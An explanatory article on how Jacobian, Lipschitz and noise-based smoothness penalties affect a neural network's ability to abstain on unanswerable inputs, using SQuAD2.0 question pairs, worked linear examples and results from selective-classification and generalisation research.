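# Jacobian and Smoothness Penalties in Neural Networks and Their Effect on Abstention

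## What is a sensitivity penalty, and when should a network give no answer?

A sensitivity penalty, usually called a smoothness penalty, is a term added to a neural network's training objective that grows when small changes to the input cause large changes to the output. It favours networks whose outputs vary gently, which often helps because much of the variation in real inputs carries no meaning. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a little camera noise. But some networks must also abstain, which means giving no answer when none is warranted, and a tiny change to the input can matter a great deal to that decision.

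Two reading-comprehension questions show the difficulty. Both come from the *Jacksonville, Florida* page of SQuAD2.0, a public dataset of short passages and questions. According to one passage, the city's government consolidated with Duval County in 1968, so the answer to "What year did consolidation cause Jacksonville to become part of Duval County?" is 1968. "What year did Jacksonville consolidate with Davis County?" has no answer because the passage doesn't mention a Davis County. The phrasing also differs slightly, but only the name matters, since replacing "Duval" with "Davis" in the first question makes it unanswerable too.

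A good reading system has to keep its answer when someone rewords the Duval question and drop it when someone changes the name. A system that still answers 1968 after the name changes is undersensitive, meaning that it keeps its answer after a change that should have altered it. A smoothness penalty in its plainest form discourages the network from reacting to either change. It is hard to say how much this harms abstention in practice, because researchers have seldom tested a network with such a penalty directly on unanswerable inputs. Much of the case rests on mathematics and on experiments with related methods.

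### How sharply a network reacts

A classifier takes a list of numbers, $x$, and returns a list of scores, $z$, one for each possible answer. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, define the input-output Jacobian $J(x)$ as the matrix of derivatives of each score with respect to each input number. A small change $\epsilon$ to the input changes the scores by approximately $J(x)\epsilon$, so when the matrix has large entries, a small change to the input can change the scores a lot.

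Take the simplest possible case, a network with two inputs and two outputs where $z_1 = 3x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. Its Jacobian has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). There are two common ways to put a single number on the size of this matrix:

- The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries, here 9 + 1 = 10.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any change to the input, here 3.

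A step of length 0.1 along $x_1$ moves the output by 0.3, while the same step along $x_2$ moves it by only 0.1. The spectral norm measures the stretch in the direction where it is largest. The squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs is the average squared stretch over all directions, which is 5 here.

A Jacobian penalty is a training term that grows with the size of this matrix. Hoffman and colleagues add $\lambda/2$ times the squared Frobenius norm, averaged over a batch of training examples, to the ordinary loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Computing the norm efficiently for a large network takes extra machinery. Suppose that $x_1$ encodes the name of the county and $x_2$ encodes the phrasing. Cutting the response to the name from 3 to 2 lowers the squared norm from 10 to 5, while removing the response to the phrasing altogether lowers it only to 9. The penalty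 by itself therefore acts most strongly on the largest response, whether or not the task needs that response. The ordinary loss counteracts this if the training data contain questions like the Davis one, and the outcome depends on $\lambda$.

A uniform smoothness penalty has the same strength for every input and every direction of change. A targeted penalty varies in strength, so in the example it could penalise sensitivity to $x_2$ but not to $x_1$. Most penalties are one-sided and penalise only high sensitivity; a two-sided penalty also penalises sensitivity that is too low. Some smoothness penalties add random noise to the input and penalise the resulting change in output, without computing a derivative.

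The Jacobian describes a network at one point, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) explains that this constant equals the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches anywhere, which is 3 for the linear example. A Jacobian penalty acts at the training examples and can leave the network steep elsewhere, but a limit on the Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs.

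Words are not numbers, so a language network first turns each word or word fragment into a vector, called its embedding, and the derivatives are taken with respect to those vectors. Replacing "Duval" with "Davis" is a jump from one vector to another. The Jacobian at the starting point predicts the effect of that jump only roughly, but the Lipschitz constant still bounds the size of the effect.

### Inputs that call for no answer

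Networks should abstain for different reasons. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) separates three: the question omits necessary information, as when a maths problem lacks a quantity; the supplied context omits it, as with Davis County; or nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, makes finer distinctions. Its six scenarios include false premises, questions that call for a personal opinion, and questions about events after the model's training. The categories overlap, as *AbstentionBench* acknowledges. For example, the Davis County question lacks support in the passage and also rests on a false premise.

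Work on classifiers adds two more reasons to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term novelty rejection for abstaining on an input very unlike the training data, which most of the literature calls an out-of-distribution input. Ambiguity rejection is abstaining in regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. The model may be too crude for the task, or the classes may overlap, so that identical measurements can belong to either class and more data does not help.

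The effect of a smoothness penalty on abstention depends on how far unanswerable inputs lie from answerable ones. Inputs that are unanswerable because information is missing tend to lie very close to answerable ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses grade-school maths problems paired with copies that lack a single variable. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), each unsolvable language puzzle is a solvable one with one example deleted.

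SQuAD 2.0, the dataset with the Jacksonville questions, is similar but less strict. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that look relevant to the passage and for which the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. When they inspected 100 of these questions by hand, 21% involved a swapped name, number or date, 20% an antonym and 9% a negation. Another 7% were in fact answerable. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, then matched unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. They found 20,240 pairs, such as a question about who runs "the public schools" in Victoria and one about who runs "the waste management". The average edit distance, a count of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one question into the other, was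 3.5. They kept the closest partner wherever there was a choice, so this average describes the dataset's closer pairs. In all these cases researchers made the pairs close on purpose, so the pairs don't show how often users ask such near misses by accident.

Questions that nobody can answer seem to lie further from answerable ones. Kamiński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using only word frequencies. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, where chance is 0.5. The classifier reached 0.94 on two datasets of questions without known answers, but only 0.24 and 0.48 on two datasets of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. The score below chance probably arises because the training data often contains the other half of a test question's pair. The 0.94 overstates the distance somewhat,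 since both datasets take their answerable questions from a different source and the classifier may have learned the difference in genre.

Questions with similar wording can still be far apart inside a network. When Kamiński and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of six language models, the average AUROC within a dataset was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models evidently separate questions that word counts cannot. To do this, they must be sensitive enough to the decisive words, and a uniform penalty reduces that kind of sensitivity. This last step is an inference, because none of this work tested a smoothness penalty.

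The definitions suggest how smoothness should act in each region. Between the Duval and Davis questions, the output has to change completely over a short distance, which requires a steep slope. Where classes overlap, the right confidence usually falls gradually as one class gives way to the other, so a smooth function fits well. An out-of-distribution input is far enough from the training data that even a gently sloping network can change its output over that distance. But nothing forces it to, and the network may remain confident far from the data. This can happen through feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs, including unfamiliar ones, to the same internal representation.

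### Two ways to abstain

One way to let a network abstain is to add a null answer, an output it learns to give when an input has no answer. The answer margin is the score of the best answer minus the score of the null answer. The network answers when the margin is positive and abstains when it is negative. For the Jacksonville pair, the margin has to change sign between "Duval" and "Davis". The network can learn prediction and abstention together, but it needs training examples with no answer.

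The alternative is to leave the list of answers unchanged and abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the highest class probability as the score. A threshold can be added to an existing classifier without retraining, but the result is only as good as the confidence score. Raising the threshold reduces errors and increases abstentions. The two designs can also be combined. The reading systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested all learned a probability that the question has no answer, and abstained when it exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. This worked slightly better than taking whichever output scored highest.

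A smoothness penalty also affects networks that abstain using a confidence threshold instead of a null answer. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, and that the constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 3, the probabilities have one of at most 1.5, so moving the input by 0.1 can change the top probability by no more than 0.15. A confidence of 0.98 on the Duval question could then fall no lower than 0.83 on a Davis question at that distance, which is still above most thresholds.

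A separate filter that checks inputs before they reach the network would avoid this limit, because the penalty doesn't affect the filter. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such filters typically handle only novelty rejection, since they judge how much an input resembles the training data. The Davis question closely resembles that data, so such a filter would probably let it through.

### Coverage, calibration and ranking

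Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. Any answer to an unanswerable input counts as an error, so a test with only answerable questions cannot detect undersensitivity like that in the Jacksonville example.

Calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A calibrated system is not necessarily good at abstaining, although people often expect it to be. Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten questions right, and we score its confidence in those ten answers in two different ways.

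| Score | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0.99 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 0.90 | 3 | 0 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones is only 0.62 (13 of 21 pairs, with ties counting half), and a threshold of 0.7 gives 50% coverage with a selective risk of 20%. A score of 0.7 for all ten answers would be just as well calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5. Score B is badly calibrated, since it assigns 90% confidence to answers that are always wrong, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 gives 70% coverage with no errors.

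Score B also reaches the limit that Rabanser and Papernot use as their benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). A classifier with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking makes no errors until coverage exceeds 70%, when it has to start accepting wrong answers. They measure how far real systems fall short of this limit and show that recalibration does little to close the gap, since any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same inputs above the threshold at a given coverage. Some methods even worsen the ranking. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning had the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases, because it maps confidences to a few values and creates ties.

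The opposite failure also occurs, where the ranking is usable but the threshold is misplaced. Kamiński and colleagues built an abstention gate from their activation classifiers and set its threshold using other datasets. For the two models they analysed in detail, the gate blocked 94–99% of maths questions, half of which were answerable, but no SQuAD questions. Within individual datasets, its ranking still beat chance in seven of eight cases.

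The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax. This can change the ranking of inputs by confidence only when there are more than two classes, and Rabanser and Papernot had to choose their example of such a change carefully. An input with scores (−2, −3, −3) has a higher confidence than one with scores (0, −0.1, −3), 0.58 against 0.51, but dividing the scores by 3 reverses the order, to 0.41 against 0.43. In their image-classification experiments, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall in selective accuracy largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most.

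A smoothness penalty that only shrank every score by the same factor would amount to temperature scaling. The network would look less overconfident but would be hardly any better at telling the Davis question from the Duval one.

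## How is a network's sensitivity measured and penalised?

The oldest Jacobian penalty for neural networks is probably double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun described in 1992. Like most later versions, it adds a squared norm to the task loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$$

Drucker and LeCun took the derivatives of the loss, whereas the Jacobian in the previous section contains the derivatives of the scores. The loss is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how the loss depends on each weight, also gives this row if it continues back to the input. Training then has to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, which is why the method is called double backpropagation. Flake and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*,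 showed that this second differentiation takes only a constant multiple of the time needed to compute an ordinary gradient, if the penalty involves one weighted combination of the outputs.

A Jacobian penalty resembles weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights. The two are identical for a network with a single linear layer, because the Jacobian is the weight matrix. They differ in a nonlinear network, since large weights don't always produce large derivatives.

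A penalty can push the Jacobian towards a target other than zero. Flake and Pearlmutter trained a small network only on the slopes of an unknown function at 100 points, and it reproduced those slopes accurately. A Jacobian term can therefore make a network steeper as well as flatter. Two-sided penalties use the same idea. The other penalties in this section push sensitivity towards zero.

### Estimating the norm from random projections

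Penalising the scores is more expensive than penalising the loss. With $C$ outputs the Jacobian has $C$ rows, and standard software computes them one at a time. On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, the exact penalty would need 1,000 backward passes per training step. Hoffman and colleagues replace them with a random estimate:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one entry for each output.
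2. Multiply each score by its entry in $v$ and add up the results, which gives a single number, $v \cdot z$.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the input, in one backward pass. The result is the row vector $v^{T}J$.
4. Add up the squares of its entries.
5. Multiply by $C$.

The last step is necessary because the squared components of a vector of length 1, one for each of the $C$ outputs, sum to 1, so each is $1/C$ on average.

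We can check the estimate on the linear network from the previous section, whose Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). If $v$ is (1, 0), the projected derivative is (3, 0), and the estimate is 2 × 9 = 18. If $v$ is (0, 1), the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The mean of the two is 10, the true squared Frobenius norm. For $v$ at angle $\theta$, the estimate is $10 + 8\cos 2\theta$, which also averages 10 over the full circle.

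A single draw can be far from the true value. In this example the standard deviation is about 5.7, more than half of that value. But training averages the penalty over a batch of examples, each with its own random vector, so with 100 examples the standard deviation falls to about 0.57. Hoffman and colleagues also prove that the variance of one draw, divided by the square of the true value, is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$, which is below 2 for any network size and any number of outputs $C$.

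In Hoffman and colleagues' test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one projection per example gave almost the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and at most about twice as long on a larger network. The penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, compared with 4.6 under weight decay. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already used the same estimator and shown that it is right on average. Hoffman and colleagues added an analysis of its error.

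### Scores, probabilities or the loss

The choice of what to differentiate matters. The table applies three versions of the penalty to the linear network, assuming that the first output is the right answer.

| Quantity differentiated | Penalty at input (0, 0), confidence 0.50 | Penalty at input (1, 0), confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10 | 10 |
| Probabilities | 1.25 | 0.041 |
| Loss | 2.5 | 0.022 |

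The network is equally steep at both inputs, but two of the three penalties are almost zero at the second. Softmax flattens when one probability approaches 1, so a large change in the scores barely changes the probabilities. Varga and colleagues point out that penalties on probabilities or on the loss therefore shrink as training succeeds, which makes their strength $\lambda$ hard to tune. Penalties on the scores don't shrink in this way, and they were less sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$.

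Penalties on the scores are probably riskier for abstention than penalties on the loss. Suppose a reading system already answers the Duval question and abstains on the Davis question, both with confidence. A penalty on the loss then has almost no effect on either question, while a penalty on the scores keeps reducing the slope around both. This is a prediction from the formulas, since nobody seems to have compared the two penalties on unanswerable questions.

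The penalties also differ in the directions they cover. Varga and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss equals $(p-y)^{T}J$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Double backpropagation therefore uses a projection of the score Jacobian, as the random estimate does, but the network's current error determines the direction. If the only outputs are an answer and a null answer, $p-y$ is a multiple of (−1, 1), and the penalty acts only on the slope of the answer margin. The Frobenius penalty also covers changes that raise both scores equally, which do not affect the decision to abstain.

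All three versions act only at the training inputs, so a network could in principle satisfy them by being flat around every training example and steep in between, like a staircase. Varga and colleagues raise this as an objection to their method, because such a network might generalise badly. They found that ordinary training rarely produces staircases and that the slopes also stay small away from the training points. That is reassuring for generalisation, but a reading system needs the staircase shape, with output that is stable around "Duval" and around "Davis" and changes sharply between them.

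Researchers have also penalised the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer before it, mainly because this required less computation. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this penalty restricts the network more than necessary. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by 10 and the next multiplies by 0.1, the whole network has a slope of 1, but the layer-wise penalty is 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. A network that amplifies a small detail to process it, and later scales the result down, would incur a large penalty.

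Most of these methods use the Frobenius norm because the spectral norm is much harder to compute. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so lowering the Frobenius norm also limits the spectral norm. In the linear network example, the spectral norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is about 3.16. Penalising one can still affect training differently from penalising the other. Reducing the network's response to $x_2$ lowers the Frobenius norm a little but leaves the spectral norm at 3, so a spectral penalty would act only on the response to $x_1$. In the earlier illustration, $x_1$ encoded the county name, and the task needs the network to respond to it.

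### Limiting the weights directly

A different approach is to restrict the weights so that the network cannot be steep anywhere. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks, but an upper bound is easy to obtain. If the activation functions between layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, as the common ReLU function does, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this bound by dividing each weight matrix $W$ by its own spectral norm $\sigma(W)$:

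$$W_{SN} = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Every normalised matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Spectral normalisation has no $\lambda$ that weighs smoothness against the task loss. An earlier method, spectral norm regularisation, has one because it adds the spectral norms to the loss as a penalty instead of fixing them at a chosen value.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a single weight matrix $W$ with little computation. It starts with any vector $v$, multiplies it by $W$ and rescales the result to length 1, then multiplies by the transpose of $W$ and rescales again. Repeating this turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), starting from a vector halfway between the axes, the first round gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second 3.00. As *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021)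 explains, one round per training step is enough, because the weights change so little between steps that the vector from the previous step is still nearly right.

Dividing this matrix by 3 reduces the response to $x_1$ from 3 to 1 and the response to $x_2$ from 1 to 1/3. For a trained network with one linear layer, this division is the same as temperature scaling, and the ratio between the two responses doesn't change. The effect during training is harder to predict, because the network learns its weights under the constraint and may distribute its limited sensitivity differently.

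The bound can also be very loose. For example, if one layer stretches only the first coordinate by 3 and the next stretches only the second by 3, the network stretches both coordinates by 3, but the product of the spectral norms is 9. Normalising both layers would give the network a constant of 1/3, although the limit allows 1. Varga and colleagues consider this looseness the trade-off for a guarantee that holds for every input, including inputs far from the data.

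### Adding noise to the input

Noise-based penalties add a small random vector $\xi$ to the input, with independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To first order, the scores change by $J(x)\xi$, and the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\xi)-f(x)\rVert^2 \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\,\xi\rVert^2 \;=\; \sigma^2\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

In the linear example, the scores change by $3\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. The squared change is $9\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2$, which averages $10\sigma^2$. Penalising the difference between the clean and noisy outputs is therefore nearly the same as applying a Jacobian penalty of strength $\sigma^2$, if the noise is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold.

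Training on noisy inputs has a similar effect to an explicit penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the squared error of a network with noisy inputs and found two extra terms. One is the squared Jacobian norm. The other multiplies the network's second derivatives by its errors, and it could be negative, which would make it useless as a penalty. At the optimum, however, the errors for each input average to almost zero, so this term is negligible. The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to output the average target for each input.

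Bishop obtains a slightly different penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each squared derivative of a probability $y$ is divided by $y(1-y)$. With the usual logistic output, this equals the squared slope of the score multiplied by $y(1-y)$. For a given slope, the penalty is therefore largest when the network is undecided and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

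### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a specific task. Several fine-tuning methods that penalise the effect of noise build on virtual adversarial training. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues search for the small input change that most alters the predicted probabilities, then penalise that alteration. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) describes the search as a form of power iteration applied to the network's behaviour around one input. The method works on unlabelled data because it compares the network only with itself. It adds at most two forward and backward passes.

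Penalising changes in the scores under small random noise penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, while using worst-case noise penalises its squared spectral norm.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought the worst-case version to language models. Their penalty for $n$ training texts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}_i-x_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),\,f(x_i)\big),$$

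where $x_i$ contains the embeddings of the text and $\ell_s$ is the KL divergence in both directions added together. Their implementation limits the change in each entry of the embeddings to 0.00001 and looks for the maximum with a single step of gradient ascent. SMART also includes a second component, which keeps each update of the model close to the previous one.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) introduced R3F, a variant that needs less computation, in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. It drops the search and compares the output on the clean embeddings with the output after random noise is added to them. By their count, a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes in ordinary fine-tuning, four in R3F and at least six in SMART. An extension, R4F, also applies spectral normalisation to the final classification layers.

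What do these penalties do to a decision between an answer and a null answer? If the network gives the answer a probability $p$, the two-way KL divergence is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the answer margin. With random noise, the average penalty is then

$$\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $m$ is the answer margin and $\nabla m$ its gradient. R3F thus reduces the slope of the quantity that decides between answering and abstaining, and does so most strongly when the network is undecided. It makes no difference whether the question has an answer, because the label doesn't appear in the formula.

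The settings suggest that the direct effect may nevertheless be small. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks, Aghajanyan and colleagues used noise of size 0.00001 and a penalty weight of at most 5. In the formula above, that gives a factor of at most $5\times10^{-10}$ in front of the squared slope. Hoffman and colleagues used a factor of 0.005 for their digit classifier, which is ten million times larger. The comparison is rough because the scales of the inputs and slopes differ, but the noise may contribute less to R3F's results than its derivation suggests. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could also make the two outputs differ, and the penalty would then act on that difference too.

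Such small noise also keeps the input very close to the original text. Replacing "Duval" with "Davis" almost certainly changes the embedding by far more than 0.00001 per entry, so these methods can affect the network's response to the swap only if flattening the network at one point also flattens it further away.

### JacHess and the problem of discrete text

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, apply an explicit Jacobian penalty to language models. They differentiate with respect to the embeddings, since the tokens (words or word fragments) are discrete. Their method, JacHess, covers every layer and penalises curvature as well as slope:

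$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\,\lVert J^{(k)}\rVert_F+\lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\lVert H_d^{(k)}\rVert_F\Big)$$

$J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s output with respect to the embeddings, so it includes the effect of all the layers below. $H_d^{(k)}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for a single number $d$ in that output, and it measures how quickly the slope changes. A layer's output can contain thousands of numbers, each with its own Hessian, so JacHess uses only a small random subset $D^{(k)}$. Ten or twenty per layer worked best, and fifty made results worse, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing.

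JacHess estimates both norms with random projections, much as Hoffman and colleagues do, but draws the entries of $v$ from a normal distribution without rescaling the vector to length 1. Such a vector has an average squared length of $C$, so the estimate needs no extra factor of $C$. For the Hessian, the calculation differentiates one output, projects the result on a random vector and differentiates again. Texts vary in length, so JacHess computes the norms for each token and adds them up. It treats tokens such as "Duval" and "the" the same way, so the penalty is uniform within each layer.

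JacHess can run in two modes. The first adds the penalty to the task loss on the labelled training texts. The second alternates between ordinary training on labelled texts and minimising the penalty alone on separate, unlabelled texts. The second mode takes 3.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning if both sets are the same size, but only about 1.22 times as long with a tenth as many unlabelled texts. It gave better benchmark results but may be more dangerous for abstention. If the penalty weakens the response to the county name in a Davis question, the task loss counteracts this directly only when the question is labelled, though training on the labelled texts may still provide some protection for unlabelled questions. Jukić and Šnajder didn't test this, as their tasks contain no questions that call for abstention.

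The weights $\lambda^{(k)}$ depend on how smooth each layer is before fine-tuning. JacHess measures the Jacobian norm $j_k$ of every layer in the original model and applies a softmax to the negative norms:

$$\lambda^{(k)}=\frac{e^{-j_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-j_l}}$$

It uses the same weights for the Jacobian and Hessian terms. Three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the smoothest layer receives the strongest penalty. In all five models that Jukić and Šnajder tried, penalising the steepest layers hardest gave lower average scores than using no penalty, even though those layers have the most sensitivity to remove. A plausible reason is that the tasks require those layers to be steep.

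## Does lower sensitivity improve generalisation?

Generalisation means performing well on inputs not seen in training. A common measure is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Networks with a small Jacobian tend to have a small gap, and a Jacobian penalty usually makes image classifiers more accurate when training examples are scarce. With plenty of examples, the improvement shrinks to about one percentage point or disappears. A related penalty has improved fine-tuned language models by 2 to 4.5 points.

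### From sensitivity to margins

The theoretical case rests on distances between inputs. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, define the classification margin $\gamma$ of a training example as the distance from it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. (The answer margin is a difference between scores, so the two are not the same.) Suppose the network classifies the example correctly, and the right class leads the runner-up by a score of $g$. The classification can change only once a change to the input has removed this lead. If the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most $s$ in the surrounding region, a change of length $r$ reduces the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s\,r$, where the $\sqrt{2}$ allows one score to fall while the other rises. Therefore

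$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,s}.$$

The paper multiplies $g$ by $\sqrt{2}$, but its proof works only if $g$ is divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The linear network with $z_1 = 3x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$ shows the error. At the input $(1, 0)$, the lead and the spectral norm are both 3, and the actual distance to the boundary is 0.95. Dividing gives a lower bound of 0.71 on this distance, which is correct, while multiplying gives 1.41, which is too large.

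The margin depends on the ratio of the lead to the norm. Dividing every score by 2 halves both, so the margin does not change. A penalty widens the margin only if it reduces the norm by a larger proportion than the lead.

To get from margins to generalisation, Sokolić and colleagues cover the space of inputs with balls of radius $\gamma/2$. Any two inputs in the same ball are at most $\gamma$ apart, so if a new input shares a ball with a training example of the same class, the network classifies it correctly. Errors can occur only where no such training example exists, and these places become rarer as the training set grows. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the generalisation gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

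$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; N\,(2C/\gamma)^k}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $m$ is the number of training examples and $C$ depends on the size and shape of the surface.

The formula is much too loose to predict error rates. With 10 classes, 50,000 examples, $k=10$ and $C=1$, the first term is 0.53 for a margin of 1 and 17 for a margin of 0.5, although no gap can exceed 1. The argument gives a reason to expect wider margins to help, but not an estimate of how much.

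It also assumes that every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, so a single near-miss pair forces $\gamma$ to be small. Suppose the Duval and Davis questions are both in the training data, 0.1 apart. Their margins cannot add up to more than 0.1, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.05, and the first term rises to about 1.7 million. The margin argument therefore doesn't support a smoothness penalty on data that contain close pairs with different labels, although it doesn't show that the penalty would be harmful.

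Older bounds were loose partly because they used the weights in place of the Jacobian. For example, if three layers of 784 units have weight matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of their spectral norms is 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 21,952. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, with every row of weights fixed to length 1. Bounds based on Frobenius norms predict that larger networks of this kind generalise worse, but the larger networks generalised better. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the training images fell as the networks grew, which fits the margin argument. On test images, however, it rose with depth, so a small Jacobian at the training inputs evidently doesn't guarantee a small one at new inputs.

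### Steepness that the task requires

A later bound separates the steepness of the network from that of the task. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, consider a network that fits its training data exactly. If every possible input lies within a distance $\delta$ of some training example $x_i$, the average distance between the network's output and the correct output is at most

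$$\delta\,\Big(L^{*}+\max_i\big(\lVert J(x_i)\rVert_2+V_i\big)\Big).$$

$L^{*}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the correct function, and $V_i$ is the most that the Jacobian varies within distance $\delta$ of $x_i$. The proof compares a new input with the nearest training example, where the network's output is correct. Between the two inputs, the correct output differs by at most $\delta L^{*}$, and the network's output differs by at most $\delta$ times the network's Lipschitz constant, which the remaining terms bound.

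A Jacobian penalty at the training inputs directly lowers only $\lVert J(x_i)\rVert_2$. It cannot change $L^{*}$, which is a property of the task. If the correct output switches from an answer to the null answer over a distance of 0.1, $L^{*}$ is at least 14, however flat the network is. More data reduces $\delta$ slowly. For ten-dimensional data, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples reduces it by only about a third. MacDonald and colleagues did not calculate the bound for a real network, which would require estimates of $V_i$ that nobody had made.

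They also prove that fitting the data requires a minimum steepness. Suppose two training inputs are 0.1 apart and their correct outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that comes within 0.1 of both outputs must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 12. They tested this idea by training two common image-classification architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used label smoothing, which moves the target outputs of different classes closer together. The more they smoothed the labels, the less the Jacobian norm grew during training. The network and the images stayed the same, so the change in targets must have caused the difference.

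### The correlation across thousands of networks

In the largest survey of sensitivity and generalisation, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found that networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on test images had a larger generalisation gap on all four image datasets they studied. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 2 to 65 layers, up to 65,536 units per layer, and different activation functions, optimisers, learning rates and initial weights. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the training data, they limited the main comparison to networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 (2,160 networks) or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100 (2,097). A smaller experiment covered the other two datasets.

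They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Four choices reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm: correct labels instead of random ones, data augmentation (adding shifted and flipped copies of the images), ReLU activations instead of ones that level off, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset. These comparisons are better evidence than a plain correlation, but each choice also changes much else about a network, so they don't show that lower sensitivity caused the smaller gap.

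Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, and they mention that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well. Softmax flattens wherever a network is confident, and networks that classify more test images correctly are probably confident on more of them. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect confidence instead of low sensitivity in the scores. This makes the survey weaker support than it seems for penalties on the scores, such as the one that Hoffman and colleagues use.

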